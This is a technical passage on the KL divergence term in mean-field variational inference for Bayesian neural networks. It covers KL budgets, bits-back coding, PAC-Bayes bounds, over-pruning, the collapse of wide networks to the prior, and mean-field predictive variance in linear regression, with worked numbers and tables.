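where s²(x_n) is the variance of the network's output at x_n under the prior. In the one-weight model (y = 2 at x = 1, all variances 1) this gives (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 nats. The sharper form, with the actual expected log-likelihood of q*, gives 1.75, and the KL term itself is 0.60. So the bound can be quite loose. It also depends heavily on the assumed noise: a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 1 makes it 100 times larger, because precise labels carry more information about the weights.

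Coker and colleagues show that for several common likelihoods the budget grows at most in proportion to the number of observations and does not depend on network width. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a cruder limit on the KL term of independent weights, the number of weights times the largest KL of any single weight. Because this limit grows with the network and the budget does not, the average KL per weight has to shrink as the network gets larger, and this starts the collapse of wide networks to the prior.

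The prior is only one possible point of comparison. For any other member r of the family, the same argument gives

KL(q* ‖ p) ≤ E_q*[ln p(D | w)] − E_r[ln p(D | w)] + KL(r ‖ p)

Using an r other than the prior helps when networks drawn from the prior predict badly. If the prior treats ten classes alike, its expected loss is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats per image, with equality only if every network drawn from it gives all classes the same probability. Random networks with large weights are often confident and wrong. Suppose their average loss is 5 nats per image, which gives a bound of 300,000 nats for 60,000 images. Now let r match the prior except in the output layer, where 2,000 weights (200 hidden units times 10 classes) have σ = 0.01. Each of these weights adds 4.1 nats to the KL term, for a total of 8,200. If the hidden units have outputs of about 1, networks drawn from r predict almost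 uniformly, and the bound falls to about 147,000 nats.

Under tempering, T multiplies the KL term, so the comparison with the prior gives the same bound on the KL divided by T. At T = 0.1 the bound is ten times as large, which is one way to understand why practitioners choose T below 1. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) study the tempered objective for networks with one hidden layer and set the factor on the KL term according to the numbers of units and observations.

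### A million weights and 60,000 images

Suppose a classifier has a million weights, with an N(0, 1) prior on each, and is trained on 60,000 images in ten equally common classes. If the prior does as well as uniform guessing, the KL budget is at most 60,000 × ln 10 ≈ 138,000 nats, or 0.138 nats per weight. The table shows how many weights could undergo each of several changes before the budget runs out, with all other weights left at the prior.

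| Mean and σ of the weight | KL per weight | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|
| mean 0, σ = 0.65 | 0.14 | 1,000,000 |
| mean 0.53, σ = 1 | 0.14 | 1,000,000 |
| mean 0, σ = 0.1 | 1.81 | 76,000 |
| mean 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.31 | 60,000 |
| mean 0, σ = 0.01 | 4.11 | 34,000 |

Narrowing every weight to σ = 0.1 would take 1.81 million nats, 13 times the budget. Dividing the budget evenly allows σ ≈ 0.65, which reduces the noise in a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1 by only about a third, from a standard deviation of 32 to about 21. The alternative is to concentrate the budget on a few tens of thousands of weights and leave the rest at σ = 1, where they add noise unless the units they feed have no effect on later layers.

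In practice, the KL term stays below even 138,000 nats. A q with a KL term that large and zero loss would have the same ELBO as uniform guessing, so if q* has a higher ELBO than guessing, its KL term is below 138,000 nats by at least the difference between the two ELBOs.

The factor of 13 is specific to a N(0, 1) prior. Under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, a weight with mean 0 and σ = 0.1 adds nothing to the KL. Moving that weight's mean to 1 adds 50 nats, compared with half a nat under the N(0, 1) prior.

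The most accurate IVON run in the previous section appears to exceed this budget more than fivefold. The 20-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 270,000 weights, and 50,000 training images give a budget of about 115,000 nats at T = 1, or 0.43 per weight. In that run (h₀ = 0.5), the share of h₀ that remains after 200,000 steps keeps σ at or below roughly 0.017, while the prior's standard deviation is 0.32. The narrow σ alone adds about 2.4 nats per weight, or 650,000 in total. This calculation from Shen and colleagues' settings is rough, but the margin is wide. Although the run was nominally at T = 1, its q can't be near the maximum of the ELBO, because uniform guessing would score higher. The network's good accuracy and calibration therefore support IVON as a training method much more than they support the ELBO as an objective.

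### The KL term as a message length

Hinton and van Camp arrived at the same objective from the theory of data compression. Their starting point is that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels do. To measure that information, they imagine a sender who has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. Both know the prior and the network's architecture. The sender transmits the labels as follows:

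1. Draw precise weights w from q, rounded to a tolerance t, using a string of random bits to make the choice.
2. Transmit w in a code based on the prior, which takes −ln p(w) − ln t nats.
3. Transmit the labels in a code based on the network's predictions, which takes −ln p(D | w) nats.
4. The receiver now has the labels too, reruns the sender's training algorithm, and obtains q.
5. Knowing q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 1.

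Those bits amount to −ln q(w) − ln t nats. The sender could replace the random bits with another message, which the receiver would recover, so we subtract their length. The tolerance cancels, and the net length for the weights is ln q(w) − ln p(w), whose average over q is the KL term. In the one-weight model with t = 0.001, transmitting w = 1 takes 8.33 nats, and subtracting 7.48 leaves 0.85. The average net length over q is 0.60. This scheme is called bits-back coding, and Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace it to work by Wallace in 1990.

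The total length of the message is therefore the negative ELBO. Without a model, the sender needs log₂ 10 bits per label. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the total for the labels of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as 199 kilobits. This equals the 138,000 nats in the example. The KL budget is the length of the labels sent without a model, because if describing the weights takes longer than that, the sender would do better to send the labels directly.

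This reading explains why σ matters as much as the mean. A million weights stored as 32-bit numbers take 32 megabits, about 200 times the length of the CIFAR-10 labels. Penalizing the size of the weights doesn't prevent this, because a tiny weight can still carry a lot of information in its later digits, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. With a N(0, 1) prior, a weight with mean 0.001 and σ = 0.000001 has a KL of 13.3 nats, even though its squared value is negligible.

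For the 2011 speech network, Graves reported a message 54% as long as a uniform code for the phoneme labels when every weight had a fixed σ of 0.075, and 29% as long when each weight had its own trained σ. Graves also used each weight's KL to measure its importance. At the optimum, most of a limited KL budget goes to the weights that matter, and the others are candidates for removal.

Blier and Ollivier then measured message lengths for image classifiers, and variational inference did poorly. On MNIST the best variational message took 22 to 24 kilobits (the paper has both figures), or 15,000 to 17,000 nats. On CIFAR-10 it took 89 kilobits, a little over half the length of the uniform code, and the network was only 62–67% accurate. They compared this with a prequential code, in which the sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the earlier ones.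 The receiver can train the same network, so the sender never transmits weights. The prequential code took 4.1 kilobits on MNIST and 45 on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 99.5% and 93.3%.

The prequential result means that the labels are far more predictable than the length of the variational message implies, and that a model with many weights can still give a short code. Blier and Ollivier name three possible causes of the gap: imperfect optimisation, a mean-field family too far from the exact posterior, and a code that would be long even under the exact posterior. They do not separate the effects of these causes. IVON has since reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but given the calculation above, this doesn't imply a short code.

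They also trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST images with random labels. Ordinary training can memorise such labels, but variational training reduced the KL term to zero and the network predicted all classes with equal probability, which is correct when the images contain no information about the labels. With the true labels, about half of the message described the weights.

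### Compressing a network to a chosen size

Bits-back coding can't be used to store a network on a phone, because step 4 requires the receiver to have the training data. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) gives a way to store just the weights in about KL(q ‖ p) nats. The sender and receiver share a random number generator, which the sender uses to draw e^KL candidate weight settings from the prior. The sender picks one with probability proportional to q(w)/p(w) and transmits only its position in the list, which takes KL nats. The receiver regenerates the list and looks up the setting at that position. This setting is approximately a draw from q.

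The list of candidates would be impossibly long for a whole network, so Havasi and colleagues split the weights into random blocks and give each a fixed allowance. A 16-bit allowance (11.09 nats) gives each block 65,536 candidates. Each block also has its own factor on the KL term, which rises slightly during training when the block's KL is over its allowance and falls when it is under. The sender encodes the blocks one at a time, fixing the weights of each and continuing to train the rest, so that later blocks can make up for poor draws in earlier ones.

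| Network and data | Version | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% |
| | lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% |
| | smallest | 1.52 kB | 0.96% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| | lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% |
| | smallest | 135 kB | 10.0% |

In these 2018 results, the compressed LeNet-5 fits within the ELBO's budget at T = 1. Its 3.03 kB are about 24 kilobits, or 12% of the length of the MNIST labels. The compressed VGG-16 with 6.57% error is 159 times smaller than the original, but its 384 kB are about 3.1 megabits, more than 18 times the 166 kilobits of the CIFAR-10 labels. Even the smallest version exceeds the budget by a factor of 6.5. If the prior predicts about as well as uniform guessing, a KL term of 3.1 megabits can only be optimal at a temperature of about 0.05 or below. Havasi and colleagues choose the size first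 and let the factor on the KL term follow, and they don't claim to be strictly Bayesian.

### The KL term in generalisation bounds

PAC-Bayes theory uses the same quantity to guarantee performance on new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Suppose someone fixes p before seeing n training examples, and q is any distribution over weights at all. Let R̂ be the average training error of networks drawn from q and R their average error on new data. Then, in the version that *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) starts from, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every q at once:

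kl(R̂ ‖ R) ≤ [KL(q ‖ p) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n

Here kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities a and b. A looser form is easier to read:

R ≤ R̂ + √( [KL(q ‖ p) + ln(2√n / δ)] / (2n) )

The guarantee depends on the KL term per training example. In the worked example, the full budget is ln 10 per image. With zero training error, the first formula then guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/10 = 90%, the same as guessing, and the looser form gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. With a tenth of the budget and the same training error, the first formula guarantees an error of at most about 21%.

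The first useful numbers for modern networks came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the bound. The prior had its mean at the random starting weights instead of zero, so that q only had to account for how far training had moved each weight. The results for three of the networks were:

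| Labels | Weights | KL term (nats) | Test error of q | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| true | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | above 100% |

Increasing the number of weights fivefold raised the KL term by only two thirds, so the KL term depends much more on what the network has learned than on its size. For two classes, the ELBO's budget would be 55,000 × ln 2 ≈ 38,000 nats. The networks trained on true labels are well below this budget, and the one trained on random labels exceeds it by a factor of five. Dziugaite and Roy note that the optimiser should ideally have driven the random-label network's KL term to nearly zero, as happened in Blier and Ollivier's experiment.

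The guarantee of 16% is still nearly five times the actual error, and the gap has not closed since. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) describes the best current PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than an ordinary estimate from held-out data. Recent work has changed the form of the bounds more than it has changed this conclusion. For instance, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) builds on the same inequality, with the same KL term divided by n.

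One variant has a direct link to tempering. For a loss between 0 and C, and a constant λ > 0 chosen in advance, the Catoni bound, as stated in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), is

expected new loss ≤ expected training loss + λC²/(8n) + [KL(q ‖ p) + ln(1/δ)] / λ

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the q that minimises the right-hand side also maximises a tempered ELBO at T = n/λ. The guarantee applies only to a capped log-likelihood, because the log-likelihood has no lower limit. At T = 1 the middle term is C²/8 regardless of the amount of data, so the bound never becomes tight at that temperature. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compared bounds for language models that judge the safety of other models' outputs, and found that a generalised Catoni bound was tighter than four alternatives by 0.015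 to 0.069 on average.

### What the KL term reveals about calibration

The KL term does not measure calibration under any of these interpretations. PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to the error rate of a network with randomly drawn weights, not to the calibration of the probabilities obtained by averaging many such networks.

The same KL can also correspond to different predictions. In the first two rows of the table for the million-weight network, each weight has a KL of 0.14 nats. In one row the standard deviation has dropped by a third and the mean is unchanged, while in the other the mean has moved and the standard deviation is still that of the prior. The same predictions can also have different KL terms. Kurle and colleagues compare a mean-field q with a mixture of all its equivalent copies, such as those made by reordering hidden units. Both have the same expected log-likelihood, but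 under a prior that treats the units alike, the mixture has a smaller KL term. The mean-field KL term therefore includes an amount unrelated to the network's predictions, which can be as large as ln(1000!) ≈ 5,900 nats for a layer of 1,000 units.

A KL term near zero means that the predictions are close to those of the prior. Such predictions can be almost perfectly calibrated even when the model has learned nothing, as in the IVON run in the previous section. Staying close to the prior was correct for Blier and Ollivier's random labels, but it would be a failure on MNIST with true labels, where an ordinary network is 98% accurate. The negative log-likelihood on held-out data distinguishes the two cases, while the KL term doesn't.

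A large KL term can also accompany either good or poor predictions. Dziugaite and Roy fitted a network to random labels and got a KL term of 201,131 nats, 11% training error and 50% test error, so most of that information was useless for new images. But in the simulations of *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025), a smaller multiplier on the KL term, which permits a larger KL, improved prediction error and the interval score in every setting. The interval score rewards prediction intervals that are narrow and still contain the true value.

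The KL term is more useful for checking the training. If it is well above the budget at T = 1, either the optimiser has not maximised the ELBO or the multiplier on the KL term is wrong. A million weights initialised at σ = 0.01 under a N(0, 1) prior start with a KL of about 4.1 million nats, 30 times the budget in the worked example, so a run that stops early can easily still be above the budget.

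## Why wide networks fall back to the prior

A wider network has more weights, but the amount of KL that a better fit to the data can offset does not grow with them. In small networks trained on small datasets, variational inference stays within this limit by switching off some hidden units. In very wide networks even this does not help, and under certain conditions the best mean-field Gaussian makes almost the same predictions as the prior.

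### Over-pruning

A hidden unit affects the prediction only through its output weight. If q concentrates that weight near zero, the unit's incoming weights have almost no effect on the likelihood, so the best distribution for them is the prior, where their KL term is zero. Trippe and Turner (2018) call this over-pruning in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*.

For a unit with 13 inputs and a N(0, 1) prior on every weight, silencing the unit by giving its output weight a posterior with mean 0 and σ = 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term. Keeping the unit in use with σ = 0.1 on each incoming weight adds 13 × 1.81 ≈ 24 nats, even if the means stay at 0. Leaving the output weight at the prior would add nothing, but the unit would then put random noise into every prediction. Silencing the unit therefore often gives the best value of the variational objective.

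Trippe and Turner found this in a network with 50 tanh units, trained on 506 records of Boston house prices with 13 inputs each. In the fitted q, 39 units had output weights concentrated near zero and incoming weights at the prior. The ELBO improved throughout training, but the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data, a sign of underfitting.

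Poor optimisation could have caused the pruning, so they also tried a case where the true weights were known. They drew a network with 50 units from the prior, generated 5, 25 or 100 noisy observations from it, and started q at the true weights with small variances. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more observations. The functions drawn from q consisted of a few steps, one for each tanh unit still in use. With five observations, most output weights should have had wide posterior distributions, but q concentrated them near zero.

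A more flexible q can therefore predict worse. Trippe and Turner compared three Gaussian families on six small regression datasets: one with the same fixed σ for all weights or all biases, the usual mean-field Gaussian with a learned σ for each weight, and one with full correlations within each layer. Each family contains the previous one. The table gives the average test log-likelihood in nats, where higher is better:

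| Dataset | Fixed σ | Learned σ (mean-field) | Full correlations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power plant | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The most flexible family did worst on all six datasets, but it was trained without the local reparameterization trick, so noisier gradients may explain part of the gap. The mean-field Gaussian did clearly worse than the fixed σ only on the yacht data. The fixed σ also had the advantage of being tuned on held-out data, which the ELBO does not use.

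Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights of a digit classifier, and its error rate rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner suspect over-pruning in this case too, and they regard it as a defect of variational inference rather than a useful form of compression.

Eight years later, Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved an extreme version of this for linear networks with one hidden layer and suitably normalised inputs. At every width, the optimal mean-field q has at most one unit whose weights have nonzero means. This is because the data constrain only the sum of the products of incoming and outgoing means, and splitting that sum among several units never lowers the KL term.

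### The theorem for odd activations

Coker and colleagues asked in 2022 what happens to the optimal q as the width M goes to infinity. With one hidden layer, their network computes

f(x) = (1/√M) w · φ(z), with z = Wx/√D + b

where D is the number of inputs, z holds the weighted sums of the M hidden units, and φ is the activation function. Every entry of W, b and w has a N(0, 1) prior. The factor 1/√M keeps the prior predictive variance stable as the network grows.

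The theorem assumes a Gaussian likelihood and an activation that is odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), and Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. Tanh and the identity meet these conditions, and a small extension covers the sigmoid. For any fixed dataset and any depth, the predictive distribution of the optimal mean-field q converges to the prior predictive, which is the NNGP prior, as width grows. The one exception is the output layer's bias, which can still fit the average label because it is a single weight.

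The main step bounds the predictive mean. For one hidden layer and an activation whose slope is at most 1, the argument goes as follows, with ‖·‖ for the square root of a sum of squares:

1. Under a mean-field q, the output weights are independent of the hidden units, so E[f(x)] = (1/√M) E[w] · E[φ(z)]. Its absolute value is at most (1/√M) ‖E[w]‖ ‖E[φ(z)]‖.
2. Let z′ = z − E[z]. This is Gaussian with mean zero, so z′ and −z′ have the same distribution. Since φ is odd, E[φ(z′)] = 0.
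3. It follows that E[φ(z)] = E[φ(z) − φ(z′)]. The activation never changes by more than its input does, so ‖E[φ(z)]‖ ≤ ‖E[z]‖ ≤ ‖E[W]‖ ‖x‖/√D + ‖E[b]‖.
4. The KL term includes half the sum of all the squared means. Each of ‖E[w]‖, ‖E[W]‖ and ‖E[b]‖ is therefore at most √(2 KL).
5. Putting these together gives

|E[f(x)]| ≤ (2/√M) (1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term of the optimal q can't exceed the budget, which has an upper bound that does not depend on the network width M. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero as M grows.

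A longer argument gives a similar bound for the predictive variance, which approaches its prior value. With a Gaussian likelihood, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs at the training inputs. If both approach their prior values, the gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior goes to zero. The KL term of the optimal q can't exceed that gain, so it goes to zero too. For logistic classification and for regression with heavy-tailed Student's t noise, Coker and colleagues prove that the mean and variance converge, but leave the convergence of the whole distribution as a conjecture.

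### Two data points

Their simplest test has two observations, y = −1 at x = −1 and y = 1 at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.025. They trained ten networks at each width. Above a width of about 1,000, the predictive mean stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero everywhere between the two points.

The bound is far too loose to predict this. The general formula from Coker and colleagues puts the KL budget for these data at no more than 160 nats, so at a width of 1,000 the bound allows a predictive mean as large as 20. The bound drops below 0.01 only at a width of about 4 billion. Coker and colleagues say that their bounds are too loose for the widths people normally train.

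For a linear network without biases, we can calculate the optimum exactly. A unit whose incoming and output weights have means a and b contributes abx/√M to the network's mean output. These means add ½(a² + b²) to the KL term, and this amount is at least |ab|. A slope of 1 therefore adds at least √M nats, which is 10 nats at a width of 100 and 100 nats at a width of 10,000. Fitting the two points perfectly, instead of predicting zero, raises the log-likelihood by only 40 nats. Smaller slopes gain more per unit of slope, but never more than 80 nats, so the optimal slope is zero once √M exceeds 80, which is a width of 6,400.

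Solving Zhang and Randrianarisoa's optimality conditions for these two points gives the following predictions at x = 1, where the prior predictive has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Network | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| mean-field, width 100 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| mean-field, width 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| mean-field, width 10,000 | 0 | 0.98 |
| exact posterior, infinite width | 0.99 | 0.012 |

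As width grows, the predictive variance reverts to the prior before the mean does. At a width of 1,000, the mean still fits the data to some extent, but the variance at a training input is nearly that of the prior.

Coker and colleagues also trained tanh networks on larger datasets. Two came from the public UCI repository: 1,030 measurements of concrete strength and 103 of slump, which is how far wet concrete sags. Two others were synthetic, with 100 points each. As the networks got wider, the predictive mean moved toward the prior mean and the error on the data increased.

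An earlier workshop paper, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, tested widths up to 32,000 and included 27 winning times from Olympic marathons. The predictive variance moved toward the prior there too, but was still far from it at the largest width. Starting q with tiny variances, or with means already trained to fit the data, made little difference.

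### Depth and sample size

More data raise the budget and so delay the collapse. Zhang and Randrianarisoa give an explicit threshold for linear networks with one hidden layer. With n observations, d inputs and noise variance σ², all the means are zero once

M > (n/σ²)² ‖R‖² / d

where R holds the least-squares coefficients. For the two data points this gives 6,400 again. Ten times as many observations raise the threshold a hundredfold, and so does a tenth of the noise variance. Lowering the temperature T acts like lowering the noise variance, which is why tempering is a natural remedy for wide networks.

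For nonlinear networks with L hidden layers, the bound on the predictive mean is proportional to KL^((L+1)/2)/√M, with a constant that grows with depth. The KL budget grows at most linearly with the number of observations N, so the mean must approach its prior value whenever N^(L+1)/M goes to zero. Coker and colleagues state the same condition for the variance, but their variance bound contains a higher power of the KL term, which gives the stricter condition that N^(2L+2)/M goes to zero.

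Deeper linear networks collapse more readily, although these formulas seem to imply the opposite because deeper networks have to be wider before the bound applies. With a KL term of 100 nats and a width of 10,000, the largest possible slope of a linear network with one input is 1 with one hidden layer, about 0.05 with two, and 0.0025 with three. Every extra layer divides the output by another √M = 100, and the KL term has to cover the means of all the layers. For nonlinear networks, Coker and colleagues leave open whether depth speeds up or slows the collapse.

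The bounds guarantee failure above a certain width, but narrower networks can also fail. In the two-point experiment, the mean collapsed at widths far below those the bound covers.

### ReLU networks

The ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, is not odd, so step 2 of the proof fails. Even when its incoming weights are at the prior, a ReLU unit has a positive average output λ(x), which depends on the input. If every output weight has a mean of √(C/M) and everything else stays at the prior, the M contributions add up to a predictive mean of √C · λ(x), and the KL term is C/2 at every width.

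Coker and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample from two observations on such a curve, y = 8.24 at x = 0 and y = 11.66 at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.00234. Fitting them requires a KL term of about 213 nats, but the gain in expected log-likelihood outweighs it because the labels are large and precise. At a width of about 4 million, the ReLU network fitted both points, while a network with an odd activation fell back to the prior.

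The counterexample shows that the theorem does not extend to all activations, but a wide ReLU network can still end up close to the prior. With one hidden layer, λ(x) is proportional to √(1 + ‖x‖²/D), so it depends only on the length of the input. By the same reasoning as in the proof, all other contributions to the predictive mean shrink like 1/√M, except for a constant from the output bias. A very wide ReLU network can therefore learn little more than a multiple of λ(x) plus a constant. Since λ(x) has the same value at x = −1 and x = 1, it does not help fit the original two points, and the wide ReLU network did end up close to the prior there. The workshop paper had concluded from that dataset that wide networks ignore the data whatever their activation, which the counterexample later disproved.

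On some of the other datasets, wider ReLU networks were closer to the prior than narrow ones, and on others they were further away. The wider networks fitted the data worse on all of them.

Larger image classifiers do not show an obvious collapse. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained mean-field versions of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the usual width. Averaging predictions over draws from q gave nearly the same accuracy as using the mean weights alone, so the weight noise did not swamp the signal. The theorem does not cover their setting, because the networks are convolutional classifiers with an activation similar to ReLU, and the prior variance is fixed at 0.01 instead of shrinking with the width.

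Such networks also probably do not reach the maximum of the ELBO. At 32 times the usual width, the network has roughly 280 million weights, so the CIFAR-10 budget of about 115,000 nats allows 0.0004 nats per weight, enough to lower each weight's variance by about 4%. A trained network can be accurate because its q is still far from this optimum, as with the IVON run discussed earlier.

### Why the exact posterior does not collapse

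The exact posterior of a wide network still depends on the data. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that if the prior over functions converges as the width grows, the posterior over functions converges to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the limiting prior. The proof requires only that the likelihood be a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs at the training inputs, so it covers classification as well as regression.

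One experiment compared the posteriors of networks with three hidden layers and widths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) posterior. For each width, it drew 2 million networks from the prior and kept each one with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which produces exact posterior samples, leaving between 3,187 and 8,596 networks. By a width of 1,000, their predictive mean and variance were indistinguishable from those of the NNGP posterior. Approximate sampling also works well in large networks, according to *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026). In ReLU networks, extra width makes it exponentially less likely that a sampler gets stuck where the gradient vanishes.

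More surprisingly, Hron and colleagues show that the exact posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights, except the output bias, also converges to the prior as the width grows. So individual weights returning to the prior can't explain why a mean-field network ignores the data. The exact posterior stores information from the data in weak correlations across a huge number of weights.

In the linear network with two data points, flipping the signs of both weights of a unit changes neither the prior nor the network's output, so each weight has mean zero under the exact posterior. The predictive mean of 0.99 at x = 1 comes entirely from the correlation between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. At a width of 10,000 this correlation is only about 0.01, but 10,000 units contribute to the sum. In a very wide network, the exact posterior over all the weights is only 2.2 nats from the prior.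 A mean-field q has no correlations, so it can only produce a slope of 0.99 by shifting the means, which takes about 99 nats at a width of 10,000.

Kurle and colleagues trace the problem to weight changes that don't affect the likelihood. Their simplest model predicts the average of K weights, with a prior variance of K so that the prior predictive does not depend on K. The data constrain only the sum of the weights, so the exact posterior stays wide in directions that keep the sum fixed, such as raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. A mean-field q can make the sum precise only by making every weight precise, so the KL term also penalizes precision in the K − 1 directions that do not affect the predictions.

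As the previous section noted, a mean-field q can have a larger KL term than a mixture of all its equivalent copies that fits the data equally well. This difference vanishes when q equals the prior, which biases the ELBO towards the prior. With ten identical observations of y = 1 and a noise variance of 0.059, the KL term of a mean-field q that predicts as well as the exact posterior grows by about 2.1 nats per additional weight. The KL budget is at most 171 nats, so such a q is no longer optimal beyond about 80 weights. At 1,000 weights, the optimal mean-field q has a predictive variance of 0.85, compared with 1 under the prior and 0.006 under the exact posterior. Its predictive mean is still correct because this model has only one layer of weights, and so no products of means.

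## Predictive variance near and away from the training data

At a width of 1,000, the mean-field network in the previous section had a predictive variance of 0.88 at a training input, while the exact value for an infinitely wide network is 0.012. Blei and colleagues write that variational inference "generally underestimates the variance of the posterior density", but that warning is about the weights, and a prediction depends on combinations of weights. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian linear regression, where the exact and the variational posterior both have explicit formulas. They proved that the mean-field predictive variance is on average too large for inputs like the training data.

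### The two posteriors in linear regression

The model's output is w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². It has P weights, each with an independent prior of mean 0 and precision α (precision is the reciprocal of variance). The exact posterior is Gaussian, with a mean μ and the precision matrix

Λ = αI + XᵀX/σ²

where each row of X is one training input and I is the identity matrix. Let C be the inverse of Λ, which is the exact covariance. For a mean-field q with means m and variances d_j, the divergence from the exact posterior is

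KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = ½ [ (m − μ)ᵀ Λ (m − μ) + Σ_j (Λ_jj d_j − ln d_j) ] + constant

The first term is smallest when m = μ, so the variational mean is exact. Setting the derivative with respect to d_j to zero gives d_j = 1/Λ_jj, the reciprocal of a diagonal entry of the exact precision. Because the means agree, the two predictions can differ only in variance. Apart from the label noise, the variance at an input x is xᵀCx under the exact posterior and Σ_j d_j x_j² under q.

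Odgers and colleagues rewrite d_j in a way that makes the comparison easier. The exact posterior has P perpendicular axes, the eigenvectors of C, and a variance δ_k along each, the corresponding eigenvalue. Let s_jk be the squared component of axis k in the direction of weight j. For each weight these shares add up to one, and

exact variance of weight j = Σ_k s_jk δ_k

variational variance of weight j = 1 / Σ_k (s_jk / δ_k)

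The exact variance is a weighted arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues, and the variational variance is their harmonic mean with the same weighting. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so q never overestimates the variance of a single weight. Margossian and Saul (2023) already proved this by another route in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*.

But a harmonic mean also can't fall below the smallest number it averages. Every d_j is therefore at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue, and so is the variance of q in any direction. This makes q too wide along the exact posterior's narrowest axis, unless the two have the same variance there. When all weights have the same prior variance, this axis is the direction in which the training inputs vary most, their first principal component.

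### One data direction, from two weights to 1,024

Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the data add a precision of 98 along the diagonal of a two-dimensional input space, as would 98 observations with noise variance 1, half at x = (0.71, 0.71) and half at (−0.71, −0.71). The exact posterior precision matrix has 50 in both diagonal entries and 49 in the others, so both variational variances are 1/50 = 0.02. The predictive variance under q is then also 0.02 for any input of length 1. The exact variance is 1/99 ≈ 0.0101 along the data and 1 perpendicular to it, so the variance under q is about twice the exact value along the data and 50 times too small perpendicular to it.

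Now suppose the model has P weights and the inputs lie along the direction in which all P coordinates are equal. The model then has P copies of one feature, each scaled down by √P. The exact predictions stay the same, because the sum of the weights divided by √P has the prior N(0, 1) for any P. The mean-field solution changes, because the precision of 98 is divided among P diagonal entries, giving each only 98/P.

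| Number of weights | Exact variance of each weight | Variational variance of each weight | Variational ÷ exact predictive variance, along the data | The same ratio, across the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1 | (no such direction) |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.020 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.938 | 0.140 | 13.9 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.992 | 0.566 | 56 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 90 | 0.91 |

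With 1,024 weights, each variational variance is only 9% below the exact one, but the predictive variance along the data is 0.913, about 90 times too large and close to the prior's value of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that as P grows, the variational predictive variance at every input approaches that of the prior. Kurle and colleagues found the same effect in 2022. Their model, an average of K weights, is this example in different notation.

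As in that model, the KL budget keeps q wide. Reducing the variance along the data from 1 to the exact value of 0.0101 would raise the expected log-likelihood by about 48.5 nats, but narrowing the distributions over all 1,024 weights to do so would add about 1,850 nats to the KL term.

The error also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the same data lay along a coordinate axis, the precision matrix would be diagonal and the mean-field solution would be exact at any P. Rotating the inputs doesn't affect the exact predictions, because the prior is the same in every direction.

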